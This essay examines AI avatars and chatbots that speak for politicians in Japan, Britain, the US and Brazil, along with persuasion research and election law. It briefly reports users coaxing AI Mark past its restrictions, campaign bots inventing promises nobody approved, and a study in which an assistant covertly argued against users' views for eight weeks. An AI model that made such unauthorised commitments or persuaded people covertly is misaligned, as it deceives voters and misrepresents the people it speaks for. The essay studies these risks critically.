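The chatbot let far more people take part, but very few of their suggestions got into the manifesto. People who made suggestions without it may have sent more small corrections, which are easy to accept. They may also have known better what a usable proposal looks like. Either way, the number of suggestions is a poor measure of voters' influence.

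Anno chooses which suggestions to accept. He told Schneier and Sanders that the people who use these tools may not be typical and that the AI may distort what they say, so he uses the tools to find views he had not considered rather than to count support. In *デジタル民主主義に関する取組紹介*, a set of slides for a government panel, he raises the possibility of linking such tools to Japan's national ID system to give each person one vote. That would stop people from voting twice, but the users would still be only those who chose to take part.

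### What Anno did next

By December 2024, Anno was advising GovTech Tokyo, which works on the city's digital services, and sitting on Tokyo's AI strategy council, according to the minutes in the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *第１回東京都 AI 戦略会議* (2024). He then founded a party, Team Mirai, and in July 2025 won a seat in the upper house of Japan's parliament, the Diet. The party received more than 1.5 million votes.

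The avatar's role had become less clear by then. In Mie prefecture, Team Mirai told voters in an official election bulletin that "AI Anno" was taking questions by phone. In Miyagi, the party gave the same phone number in the bulletin of another candidate, Nasuka Sumino, but called the service a "policy AI". If the same system answered callers in both prefectures, an AI version of one politician was also speaking for his party. Callers in Miyagi might have assumed Sumino agreed with every answer.

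Team Mirai has since built an AI interviewer that asks voters for their view on a subject, then for their reasons, and then whether they would think the same in a slightly different case. One person interviewed about a bill to shrink the Diet kept turning away from the details of the electoral system. This person cared that a smaller Diet would show the public that politicians could reform themselves, a reason an ordinary poll would probably have missed. Many other conversations are short, and some are not serious. By the national election of early 2026, people had spent about 8,000 hours with the interviewer, according to Schneier on Security's *Japan’s Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It*.

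Another of the party's apps explains bills before the Diet. Each bill has its own page, where the party posts its position if it has one, and a chatbot beside the page answers questions about the bill. Separating the party's position from the chatbot's answers is sensible because readers can see which words the party itself has published.

### Mark Sewards and AI Mark

Sewards, a Labour MP from West Yorkshire, launched the chatbot AI Mark in August 2025. The idea came from Jeremy Smith, who runs the startup Neural Voice in Sewards's constituency. The company built it for free, and TheyWorkForYou's *Mark Sewards* page lists £3,000 from Neural Voice AI in the MP's register of interests, which may be the value of that work. Neural Voice's chairman, Steve Endacott, was the businessman behind AI Steve, the AI candidate in the 2024 British election.

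The developers built the AI version of MP Mark Sewards using his contributions in Parliament, social media profiles and past correspondence with constituents about policy, according to West Leeds Dispatch's *MP Mark Sewards launches AI version of himself*. Sewards writes in *What ‘AI Mark’ taught me about the realities of the new technology* that they also used his stances and his usual solutions to casework, the help MPs give residents with problems such as housing. The underlying model was OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Neither account explains what the developers did about personal details in the correspondence.

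Sewards also spent about two hours recording his voice. He thought the bot sounded too posh and direct, and some users thought it was angry when it could not answer. eWeek's *UK Politician Launches First AI Bot of an MP* reports that its face was a cartoon based on his photograph. Few people would therefore have mistaken it for a live video call.

AI Mark answered constituents' questions about potholes, street lighting and housing. On national politics, it mostly kept to the party line. When PoliticsHome asked about the government's ban on the protest group Palestine Action, it replied that Sewards would "support dialogue and peaceful actions" but accepted the need for laws to keep order. It was unclear from this reply whether he supported the ban, although an MP can be expected to have a position on such bans because they need Parliament's approval.

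AI Mark gave a more open answer about Tony Blair, saying that his decision to enter the Iraq war had "significantly affected Labour's legacy". Few historians would disagree, but a Labour MP might prefer not to say so unprompted.

The clearest difference between Sewards and his chatbot concerned AI itself. The Independent's *MP creates an AI version of himself* reports that Sewards had told residents they must embrace the AI revolution "or be left behind". When a writer for PC Gamer asked AI Mark for his views on AI, it gave none and replied that Sewards wanted more money for state schools. It then would not give his views on education either. These replies did not attribute a false position to Sewards, but voters could learn less from them than from his own public statements.

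Some of this caution was deliberate, as AI Mark was not supposed to give opinions on opposition politicians or the prime minister. Many visitors tried to make it misbehave, and PoliticsHome got it to write a haiku about Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK. Sewards found that the chatbot needed looser restrictions to hold useful conversations, but loosening them even slightly made it more likely to write dating profiles on request. After thousands of conversations, he tightened the restrictions until it responded only to key phrases.

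Anno had an easier task in this respect because most of what voters wanted to know from a candidate was in one document, while people can bring an MP almost any problem.

Lib Dem Voice's *AI Chatbots should not play a role in our parliamentary democracy* rejected the idea outright. Smith defended it in West Leeds Dispatch, saying that MPs have limited time and that most people do not know their MP's name, let alone what their MP stands for. Sewards answered that AI Mark was never meant to replace him or his staff and was more like "a clever voicemail". At the launch he had hoped that AI would make MPs' offices more efficient, but he later admitted that the chatbot saved no time because he read every transcript in case it had missed a constituent's question.

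### What consent covers

When Anno's avatar answered from his manifesto, his consent covered almost everything that mattered. He had approved the text, and voters could compare the reply with it. The avatar did the job of a press officer with a briefing book and was available at any hour.

A politician's consent covers much less when her chatbot improvises. Suppose a rail strike begins this morning and a voter asks Senator Brandt's chatbot whether she supports it. The chatbot can compose an answer that sounds like her, but Brandt approved the system last year and has not yet decided her position on the strike. Anno's method would have the chatbot decline to answer until Brandt or her staff wrote a response. Sewards's method of reading transcripts would catch a mistake only after the voter had heard it, and Brandt would then have to find that voter to correct it.

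An AI that stands in for an elected representative raises a more serious problem. A tenant who tells her MP about damp in her flat wants him to press the council, and perhaps to reconsider his view of housing law. AI Mark could record the complaint, but it could not decide to do either. If Sewards had not read the transcripts, tenants would have wrongly believed that they had told their MP about their problems. His consent could not make that acceptable, because he owes the tenants a duty to listen.

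### Can an AI version represent anyone?

Edmund Burke told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that an MP owes them his judgement and should not simply obey their opinions. An AI version of a politician fails this standard if it only repeats approved positions, since that takes no judgement, but also if it forms new ones, since nobody elected it to judge for them. But Burke also wanted representatives to stay in close and open communication with their constituents, and Anno and Smith say that is the purpose of their systems.

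A politician's consent gives an AI version of them authority to speak, but it does not make anyone respond to what voters tell it. Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) helps to explain why consent is therefore not enough. Some theories define representatives by the authority they receive at the start, and others by having to answer to voters at the end. Pitkin argued that both leave out what representatives should do in between, which is to act in people's interests and respond to their wishes.

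Schneier and Sanders defend Anno's use of AI. They argue that AI increases the power of whoever uses it, and that Anno used it to listen to more people than he could have met. In their view, he remained fully responsible for his manifesto because he decided which proposals to accept. This is a good defence of Anno's whole system, but a weaker one of an avatar by itself. Another point in the avatar's favour is that few of the people who questioned it would otherwise have had a conversation with Anno, and many would have received only a leaflet.

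Panagopoulou (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and democracy*, accepts that AI can give citizens a place to take part in decisions, but warns that it can also impose an "average" of existing knowledge on public thinking. AI Mark's cautious answers show how this could happen to an MP's views. Voters who want to know where he differs from his party would learn little from a chatbot that keeps to the party line. Panagopoulou also objects that a few technology companies control almost every stage of AI development with little public oversight. Dean.Bot's makers had already discovered that they depended on such companies.

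*One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes giving AI agents to citizens rather than to politicians. Each agent would know its owner's opinions, read proposed laws and vote on them, and the owner could overrule it at any time. This would bring back direct democracy, whereas an AI version of a politician leaves decisions with the politician. Lavi concedes that people who bear no responsibility for the results may choose carelessly, that others could manipulate the agents, and that the plan needs leaders willing to set it up and then give up their own power.

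Some people are interested in letting AI make political decisions, but their interest may be shallow. Gudiño-Rosero cites a survey in which 25% of respondents favoured letting AI make important decisions about running their country, while 70% thought digital transformation needed to be controlled. In Tama City, a suburb of Tokyo with 150,000 people, support for an "AI mayor" fell in later elections, to 516 votes in 2022.

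Anno's approach keeps the decisions with a person, but the more people take part, the harder it is for that person to read everything they say. Team Mirai's software condensed more than 36,000 messages about the size of the Diet into 13 findings. The findings cite individual interviews, which the party publishes anonymously, so anyone can check a summary against what people said. A politician who reads only the findings still relies on a model to select whose views he sees. Sewards avoided this by reading every conversation himself, which he could do for one constituency but would struggle to do for a country.

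## AI text messages in the voice of US candidates

Voters had to seek out AI Mark and Anno's avatar, but in the 2026 US midterm elections, campaigns used chatbots to text voters. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026), an NPR report, describes companies selling bots that imitate candidates and can hold thousands of conversations at once. One of them, Convos, worked for 10 campaigns in 2025 and had signed up roughly 50 more by July 2026. It is hard to tell how many campaigns used such bots, partly because clients prefer not to talk about it. A partner at Vector Political, another supplier, told Javaid that some clients want to protect their "secret sauce" and that nobody yet knows how the public will react.

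Some clients have doubts about AI. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, from October 2026, describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, who calls himself "personally pretty against AI" and has drafted a proposal to block new data centres that local people do not want. Parsi said texting voters with AI chatbots was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign. He did it because he wanted people to feel the campaign was listening. That is a good reason if somebody at the campaign reads what voters write, as Sewards did with AI Mark's transcripts.

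### From the first text to the reply

A campaign starts by giving Convos the candidate's biography, platform, policies and events, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. Deseret News also lists past remarks and favourite talking points.

The next step is an opening text. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist who trains campaigns to use AI, told Javaid that a person almost always writes and sends this message, and that the AI takes over once the recipient replies. Convos advises clients to keep the opening short, with an introduction and a question. Having a person send it may have a legal advantage, because federal rules require consent for political texts sent to mobile phones with an autodialer, but not for texts that a person sends individually.

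If the voter answers, the bot replies within about 30 seconds, in any language. Voters can text the same number again at any time during the campaign, and Convos says its system recognises when someone wants the messages to stop. Human staff struggle to match this. Tom Carroll, the chief executive of Convos, argues in *Political SMS Solved Scale. But Not Replies* that campaigns learned to send texts in bulk but are still learning to manage the answers. His company sells a product for this, but the problem is real, since a list of a million people can produce thousands of replies in a few days.

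Wisconsin Public Radio reports in *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) that Carroll also said Convos, unlike ChatGPT and Gemini, relies only on its client's data. But a candidate's website contains far too little text to teach a program to converse, so the bot almost certainly runs on a general language model, with the campaign's material added through retrieval, a prompt or fine-tuning. Restricting the bot to that material should reduce invented facts, but it does not prevent bad inferences. Wahl.Chat, for example, searched the FDP's own texts and still got the party's position on heating wrong.

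Some bots text as the candidate, while others introduce themselves as assistants and refer to the candidate as "she" or "he". *aKillion & Subtext launch AI texting tool for campaigns* (Mitchell, 2026) describes IONCandidate, one of the first kind. It uses a persona built from the candidate's official platform, voting record and approved messages. It replies in the candidate's voice and routes more sensitive messages elsewhere. A campaign that buys it gets an authorised AI version of the candidate. Only this kind of bot says "I will" as the candidate, but a voter may remember messages from either kind as something the candidate said.

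### The Wisconsin campaign

The best-documented use of Convos came in April 2026, when Wisconsin elected a justice to its Supreme Court. Defend Our Courts, an outside group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, hired the company less than two months before the vote, after seeing that most residents did not know whom to choose. The group texted people it had identified as undecided. Convos had trained the bot on Taylor's voting history as a state legislator, her policy positions and practical details of the election.

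In one message that a voter shared with Wisconsin Public Radio, the bot introduced itself as "a virtual assistant" and offered to answer questions about Taylor's record. Taylor's campaign said it could not control outside groups and that voters should examine the candidates independently. The bot was therefore unauthorised, like Dean.Bot, but it did not impersonate anyone.

Defend Our Courts told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded, or about 0.9%. Deseret News gives nearly the same numbers but describes the 10,000 as "conversations" that took place in less than three weeks. A response may not be a conversation, since it can be a single word asking the sender to stop. Neither report gives the cost, so neither shows whether the bot was cheaper than volunteers or advertising.

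Vector Political's figures have a similar problem. Marty Santalucia, a partner there, told Javaid that 5% to 10% of people respond, but also that the company had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. That is about one conversation for every hundred texts. Both statements could be true if the company texts people several times, counts the bot's replies among the texts, or leaves out responses that don't develop into conversations.

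Santalucia also said that 10% to 20% of those who engage exchange ten or more texts, and that a few talk to the bot for hours. If the same share applied in Wisconsin, 1,000 to 2,000 people exchanged ten or more texts, or one or two of every thousand who received a text.

Taylor won easily, but the race was so lopsided that her victory is no evidence that the bot helped.

### What the campaign learns about the voter

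Unlike a political advertisement, a texting bot records voters' questions and complaints, along with a phone number that the campaign may already have matched to a name and address. Javaid reports that campaigns use the bots to find out what each voter wants from a representative, then use this information to shape later messages. Convos gives its clients details of the most common questions, worries and frustrations.

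Santalucia described this as listening "at a scale that campaigns have never listened at before". The claim is plausible, since a candidate who finds that a third of the replies concern a closed hospital has learned something a poll might have missed, because pollsters choose their questions in advance. But a campaign can also use the same record to send each voter the part of its platform that voter will like. Anno's avatar answered on a public livestream, but text messages are private, so a campaign could stress tax cuts to one neighbour and school spending to another without either of them noticing.

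Voters also cannot easily tell who is collecting the information. A woman in Cleveland who got up to five political texts a day told Javaid that even if an AI claimed to be giving her good information, she would have no idea who was behind it.

### Promises that nobody approved

*Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* (Bayar, 2026), a Brennan Center analysis, warns that voters may receive false information or promises that the campaign does not endorse. Suppose a voter who gets a text from Senator Brandt's campaign asks whether she will keep the Sunday bus to his village. Her platform promises to "protect rural services". If the bot replies "Yes, I'll keep it running", it has turned a general aim into a specific commitment. Peters and colleagues found that models much newer than those used by the German chatbots still make this kind of commitment.

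A system that diverts sensitive messages might not catch this one, because a question about a bus does not look sensitive. The campaign's reports might not reveal it either, because they list common questions and the promise was made only once. Staff could read every transcript, but 10,000 conversations in three weeks is nearly 500 a day. The exchange is also private, so no journalist or opponent will challenge the promise unless the voter shares it.

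The risk was greater in Wisconsin because Taylor was running for a seat on a court. Wisconsin's code of judicial conduct forbids judicial candidates from promising how they will decide issues likely to come before them, or authorising others to make such promises. Voters want to know how a candidate would rule on abortion or voting districts, and a helpful-sounding answer could attribute to her a promise she is not allowed to make.

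Nathan Rifkin, co-chief executive of Scale to Win, a texting company that serves progressive campaigns, shares these worries and told Javaid that the risks outweigh the benefits. He fears that bots will give false information and that users will lead them into saying something horrific in the candidate's voice. Rifkin competes with the AI companies, so he has a business interest in criticizing them, but voters who tested AI Mark did try to make it say such things.

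Human volunteers make mistakes too. Carroll calls his product "the greatest volunteer you've ever had", and a tired student with a script may well promise a voter the Sunday bus. But a volunteer's mistake reaches only the few people they talk to, while a bot may repeat its mistake to everyone who asks the same question. A campaign that finds the mistake can, however, correct the bot for all later conversations at once, which it cannot do with two hundred volunteers.

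### Who is responsible for the promise?

Companies have long faced this question with their salespeople, and courts usually apply a doctrine called apparent authority. Someone can bind a person or organisation without real permission if the other party reasonably believes that the speaker has authority, and that belief comes from something the person or organisation did. If a shop puts a man behind its counter in its uniform, it generally has to honour the prices he quotes, even if the manager privately told him not to quote any.

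Brandt's campaign would meet both conditions. It sent the text under her name and invited questions, so a voter could reasonably take the reply as hers. A bot is not a legal person, however, and the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US agency law, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them. On that view, the bot's words are the campaign's own, and no doctrine about agents is needed. Both approaches attribute the reply to the campaign, as most voters would expect.

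A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the best-known ruling on a chatbot's promise. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and pointed out that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal rejected both arguments, finding that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that a customer had no reason to trust one page of the site over another. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

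The ruling comes from a small-claims body in British Columbia and does not bind American courts. It also concerned misleading a customer and did not rest on apparent authority. But its reasoning counts against a campaign that blames its bot or expects voters to check each reply against the platform.

The voter with the bus still has no claim like Moffatt's, because Moffatt paid for a ticket and could show what he had lost. American courts have generally refused to treat campaign promises as enforceable contracts, and the Constitution strongly protects political speech. The law can therefore settle whose promise it was and still give the voter no way to enforce it. Someone who donated because of a bot's false promise might have a better case, since they paid money.

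Defend Our Courts, an outside group, would be responsible for its bot's statements. Taylor did nothing to suggest that the group or its assistant spoke for her, so the doctrine of apparent authority would not make her responsible for them. But voters who received a false promise would be disappointed in Taylor, who had no control over the bot and no list of the people it had misinformed. Campaign finance law would also have discouraged her from working with the group to correct the bot.

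A campaign might limit its responsibility for a bot's answers by giving notice that only its published platform is official. In agency law, a clear notice can make it unreasonable for a voter to believe that the bot speaks for the campaign. But such a notice is hard to reconcile with an invitation to ask the bot anything, because the campaign would be asking people to rely on answers that it declines to take responsibility for.

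### What disclosure laws require

According to Javaid, campaigns in California and North Dakota must tell recipients in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant. As of July 2026, New Jersey might soon require campaigns to disclose when they use generative AI to give voters election-related information. Federal law has no such general requirement, and state deepfake laws, which cover images, video and voices, mostly do not apply to written replies.

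California's first law on the subject, passed in 2018, was narrower than the rule Javaid describes. It banned using a bot to communicate online with someone in California to influence a vote, but only if the user intended to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content. A prosecutor therefore had to prove intent, and anyone who clearly disclosed the bot did not break this law. The law also defined "online" in terms of websites and apps, so it was unclear whether an ordinary text message counted. A duty to disclose in the first message avoids the argument about intent because compliance depends only on whether the message contains the notice.

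That duty raises the question of which message counts as the first. If a person sends the opening text and the bot then takes over, a campaign might argue that the notice belongs in the bot's first reply. A notice in the opening text would serve voters better, since they could then decide whether to answer at all. It takes only a few words, as in the Wisconsin message, which introduced the virtual assistant while inviting questions.

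As Javaid summarises it, the New Jersey proposal seems to apply based on the type of information, whether or not a conversation takes place. It could cover a bot that only gives polling station opening hours, and perhaps also an AI-written text that a volunteer sends. Depending on how the final law defines election-related information, it might not cover a bot that argues about taxes.

Convos encourages campaigns to disclose the AI in the opening text but leaves the decision to them. Its co-founder Andrew Missey told Campaigns & Elections that some people reply more readily and talk for longer when they know they are texting an AI. His evidence is anecdotal and his company sells the product, though it makes sense that a voter would feel freer to ask a machine a basic question. If Missey is right, honest campaigns lose little by disclosing. Josh Justice, whose company Peerly sells texting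 software for human volunteers, wants campaigns to disclose immediately but does not think a disclaimer solves the problem, because campaigns started texting so that people could talk to people.

None of these rules, as Javaid describes them, requires the bot to be accurate or the candidate to approve its replies. The woman in Cleveland still would not have learned who was texting her under these rules, unless another rule required the sender to be identified. The AI companies also have their own policies, which differ on whether a campaign may run a chatbot.

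### Can such a conversation change a vote?

Two large studies from 2025 suggest that chatbots can persuade people who agree to talk to them. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues in *Science*, reports experiments with about 77,000 people in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade raised its persuasive effect by up to 51%, and better prompts raised it by up to 27%. The models persuaded mainly by supplying large amounts of information, and the changes that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A campaign that tunes its chatbot to win votes might therefore also cause it to make more false statements.

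*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, which Lin, Czarnek and colleagues published in *Nature*, is closer to a campaign because its chatbots argued for real candidates. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. Both shifts are small, but larger than researchers usually find for video advertisements. In Canada and Poland, the effects were around 10 points.

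The participants in both studies had agreed to take part and then talked about politics because the researchers asked them to. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups:

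- **Stealth.** For eight weeks, the assistant argued against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.
- **Control.** The assistant had no such instruction.
- **Overt.** The assistant had no such instruction either, but in the final survey the participant had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

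| | One overt conversation | Eight weeks of stealth |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.36 | 0.034 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.49 points | 0.05 points |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 21 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| Typical length of the passages on basic income, per conversation | 212 words | 54 words |

The stealth effect was barely distinguishable from zero, and the one-point shift in support was not distinguishable from zero. One reason is that the assistant rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the stealth group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. Another reason is probably that a passing remark in a conversation about household bills is a weak argument. Velez and colleagues estimate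 an effect of only 0.068 even among people who received at least one stealth argument because of the experiment, and people whose habits gave the assistant more chances to raise the subject were no more persuaded than the rest.

Neither result measures the effect of a candidate's texting bot. Such a bot resembles the overt chatbot in that the whole conversation is about the candidate and the voter can usually tell which side it is on. But the overt chatbot talked to people who were already completing a survey, whereas about 99% of the people texted in Wisconsin did not reply. The stealth assistant's users talked to it all the time, but about other things, which also made its message hard to deliver. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects on polarised issues and in prominent elections. They measured the overt effect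 immediately after the conversation, so the 0.36 doesn't show how much of the effect would have lasted until election day.

If all 10,000 people who replied in Wisconsin had a full conversation, and each conversation had the same effect as the overt one on support for the monthly payment, the bot would have won over roughly 2,100 people, or 0.2% of those texted. These assumptions are generous, and the real number could easily be much lower, because some replies were probably refusals and some came from people who had already decided. The effect per conversation could also have been higher, since many voters know little about judicial candidates and the group had selected people it thought were undecided. Two thousand votes would decide a very close race, but would not have changed the result of the one Taylor won.

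Voters' suspicion may reduce the effect further. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception they held, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves, with a version of ChatGPT that tried to correct it. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party, next to a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's leaders. On a scale from 0 to 4, belief in the misconception fell by 1.20 points without any warning and by 0.86 with it, so the warning reduced persuasion by 28%. People who saw the warning wrote more and argued back rather than withdrawing from the conversation.

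A Republican who gets a text from a Democratic candidate's bot knows which side it is on, provided the bot honestly identifies its sender. That should make it less persuasive than a chatbot that seems neutral, although nearly three quarters of the persuasive effect remained in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment. Participants in Velez and colleagues' overt conversations recognised that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, but they still changed their answers. A notice that names the sponsor may therefore protect voters more than one that only mentions AI, but it will not protect them completely.

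Campaigns could measure the effect of these texts directly. Defend Our Courts could have randomly split its list into three groups, sent ordinary messages to one, the bot's invitation to another and nothing to the third, and then compared their turnout in public voting records. Finding out whom people voted for would have required very large surveys, because an effect on one recipient in a hundred is hard to detect in a group's average.

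## Jair Bolsonaro's AI avatar and Brazil's election rules

The US laws on campaign chatbots require at most a notice. Brazil bans some AI versions of politicians from election campaigns, even if they are labeled and the politician has agreed to them. In 2026 the country's electoral court had to decide whether this ban applied to an AI avatar of former president Jair Bolsonaro that was used to endorse his son.

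### The video at the convention

On 25 July 2026 the right-wing Liberal Party (PL) held a convention in São Paulo to nominate Senator Flávio Bolsonaro for president. His father, former president Jair Bolsonaro, could not attend. He is serving a sentence of 27 years and three months for plotting a coup after he lost the 2022 election, and has been under house arrest since March because of his health. News Central TV's *Bolsonaro Denies Deepfake Campaign Video* (2026) reports that he may not use social media or mobile phones, or make public statements. The Supreme Court had also restricted Flávio's access to him after Flávio posted a handwritten message from his father online.

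The party instead showed its delegates a video of an AI-generated Jair Bolsonaro. The avatar introduced itself as "a simulation of my image and voice", complained of being imprisoned and silenced, and asked the audience to welcome Flávio as "the person I chose to replace me".

By the next day, a federation led by President Lula's Workers' Party (PT) had asked the Superior Electoral Court (TSE) to order the video's removal, according to The Brazilian Report's *An AI Bolsonaro tests Brazil's election courts* (2026). The federation argued that the video broke the rules on AI and amounted to campaigning before the legal start date.

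The Supreme Court separately asked Jair Bolsonaro for an explanation. His lawyers replied that he "did not authorise the use of his image and voice" for the video. They added that he had not objected in the past when his children used his image in politics, because of the "natural bond of trust between father and children".

Supreme Court Justice Alexandre de Moraes warned that Bolsonaro might have seriously violated the terms of his house arrest if he had approved the video. Moraes also thought that Flávio might have broken the ban on deepfakes, and that viewers could wrongly believe his father was taking part in the campaign. The TSE's president, Kassio Nunes Marques, took a different view, and by 30 July their disagreement was major political news (Correio Braziliense's *Uso de IA na disputa divide STF e TSE* (2026)).

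### Why this was not an ordinary forgery

Bolsonaro's own party, the PL, released the video, told viewers it was a simulation and used it to support his son. A rival who clones a politician's voice hides the cloning and usually has the clone say something the politician would reject. In the parts of the reply that News Central TV quotes, Bolsonaro's lawyers dispute that he gave permission for the video, but not that he supports his son.

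It is hard to tell what Bolsonaro permitted. Letting his children use his image is weaker permission than approving a script, but he also had a strong reason to deny approving this one, since Moraes could have held it against him. Dean Phillips had a similar reason not to consent to Dean.Bot. If Brazil's ban had an exception for consent, the case might have depended on Bolsonaro's own account of whether he consented, and he could have faced penalties for consenting.

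An avatar like this can do harm even if every word matches the politician's views. A court had barred Bolsonaro from making public statements. If his party can generate such statements for him, it gets the benefit of his endorsement while he can deny any part in it. Voters also heard a first-person claim that he had chosen Flávio while he could not lawfully answer journalists' questions about it.

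Correio da Manhã's *Cuidado! Um robô pode decidir o seu voto nas eleições deste ano* (2026) reported that the PL was already preparing further uses of the avatar in case Nunes Marques accepted the first. The newspaper imagined other parties responding with avatars of dead presidents. The PSD could have Juscelino Kubitschek endorse its candidate, Ronaldo Caiado, and the PT could have Getúlio Vargas call on workers to re-elect Lula. Neither man can give permission, and it is unclear who could give it for him.

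### The rules of 2024 and 2026

The TSE writes the detailed rules for Brazilian elections and judges disputes about them. Its *Resolução nº 23.732* (2024) introduced the main rules on AI, and its *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), which the court approved unanimously on 2 March, added more. Both amend a 2019 resolution on "electoral propaganda", the Brazilian legal term for campaign material, so the 2024 rules also applied in 2026.

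| Rule | Since | What it says |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | 2024 | Campaign material with AI-generated or AI-altered images or sound must say so and name the technology |
| Deepfakes | 2024 | Nobody may use synthetic audio or video of a person to help or harm a candidacy, even with authorisation |
| Simulated conversation | 2024 | Campaign chatbots and avatars need a label and may not simulate a conversation with the candidate or another real person |
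| Voting advice | 2026 | Companies that offer AI systems may not let them rank, recommend or favour candidates or parties, even if a user asks |
| Blackout | 2026 | From 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, nobody may publish new AI content that uses a candidate's or public figure's image, voice or statements, even with a label |

The labelling rule requires an audio message to begin with the notice, a still image to have a watermark and an audio description, and a video to have all of these. Campaigns don't have to label logos, improvements to picture or sound quality, or the customary montage that puts a candidate and a supporter in the same photograph.

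The deepfake ban covers living, dead and fictional people. Breaking it counts as abuse of political power, and candidates can lose their registration or, if already elected, their office. The 2026 resolution made platforms jointly liable if they fail to remove AI content that breaks the bans or lacks a label. It also lets a judge reverse the burden of proof when digital manipulation would be too difficult for the complainant to prove. The person responsible for the content must then show how they used AI and that the information is true.

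The propaganda rules do not cover messages that individuals exchange by consent, privately or in restricted groups. People can therefore share a deepfake in a family chat group without breaking the rules, although the campaign that made it for the election could still be liable.

The ban on simulated conversation matters most for persona-aligned models because it covers text as well as video and does not mention consent. Anno's avatar answered voters as Anno, and AI Mark answered as Sewards. Both would apparently be illegal in a Brazilian campaign, even if clearly labelled, as would the American bots that text voters as the candidate. The Wisconsin bot might have been allowed because it called itself a virtual assistant. Training slides from TRE-MT, a regional electoral court, describe a digital avatar as a fictional character, human-looking or not, created for communication.

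The rules are less clear about a party's chatbot. A party is not a "real person" in the ordinary sense, so an official Meadow Party chatbot with a label might be allowed to speak as the party. But the chatbot's purpose would be to favour one party, which the 2026 rule forbids companies that offer AI systems from doing. The resolution does not specify whether a party with a chatbot on its own website counts as such a company, or whether the company that supplies the model would be liable.

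### Should consent make a difference?

A ban that holds regardless of consent has the same advantages as OpenAI's ban on campaign chatbots. It is easier to apply and protects voters who miss the notice.

The 2024 ban burdens candidates who have good reasons to use a synthetic voice. Suppose Senator Brandt stood for election in Brazil after an illness had destroyed her voice, and wanted to deliver her speeches with a clone made from old recordings. The text of the ban covers the clone because it would be a voice created to favour her candidacy. The exceptions for quality improvements apply only to the labelling requirement. A court might well exempt her, but she would have to risk her registration as a candidate to find out. Rules in the United States and the European Union, which rely mainly on disclosure, would generally let her use the clone with a notice.

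Nunes Marques, who drafted the 2026 resolution, said when he presented it that the court meant the blackout to prevent unwanted surprises in the most critical part of the election. This makes sense, since a candidate who learns of a fake on the eve of the vote has almost no time to answer it. But the blackout also stops a candidate from publishing a new, honestly labelled AI video to correct a fake. She would have to record the correction herself or put it in writing.

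He justified the ban on voting advice by saying it would prevent algorithms from interfering in how people decide. He also denied that the rules were meant to threaten and punish campaigns, and said he wanted debate to flourish in the "real world", beyond the reach of algorithms. The TSE's *Boletim da Diretoria de Assuntos Internacionais* (2026) records that another member of the court, Dias Toffoli, presented the Brazilian rules at a regional seminar in the Dominican Republic four days after the PL convention. The court had still not decided whether those rules applied to the PL's video.

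### The ruling of 1 September

The TSE voted four to three not to fine Flávio Bolsonaro. Nunes Marques wrote the leading opinion, and Toffoli, André Mendonça and Antonio Carlos Ferreira joined him. According to TVT News' *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026), he reasoned that the event was for party members and that the avatar had not explicitly asked for votes. The PL had streamed the convention online, but the majority held that streaming does not automatically turn an endorsement at a party event into propaganda aimed at voters. AP (2026) summarised the ruling as finding that the video was for a private event before Flávio's candidacy was official.

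The court also defined a deepfake for future cases as synthetic content, made or manipulated with AI or equivalent technology, that is highly realistic and creates, reproduces or alters the image, voice or expression of a living, dead or fictional person. AP reports a 5-2 vote for this definition. Meio News' *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2026) and TVT News instead report 5-2 as the vote to apply the ban only to electoral propaganda. The court decided both points, and the second is the one that helped Flávio Bolsonaro.

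The text of the 2024 rules gives the majority some support. The article on deepfakes opens by banning certain fabricated content "in electoral propaganda", and the paragraph on deepfakes comes under that opening. If that opening limits the paragraph, a video that is not propaganda cannot break the ban.

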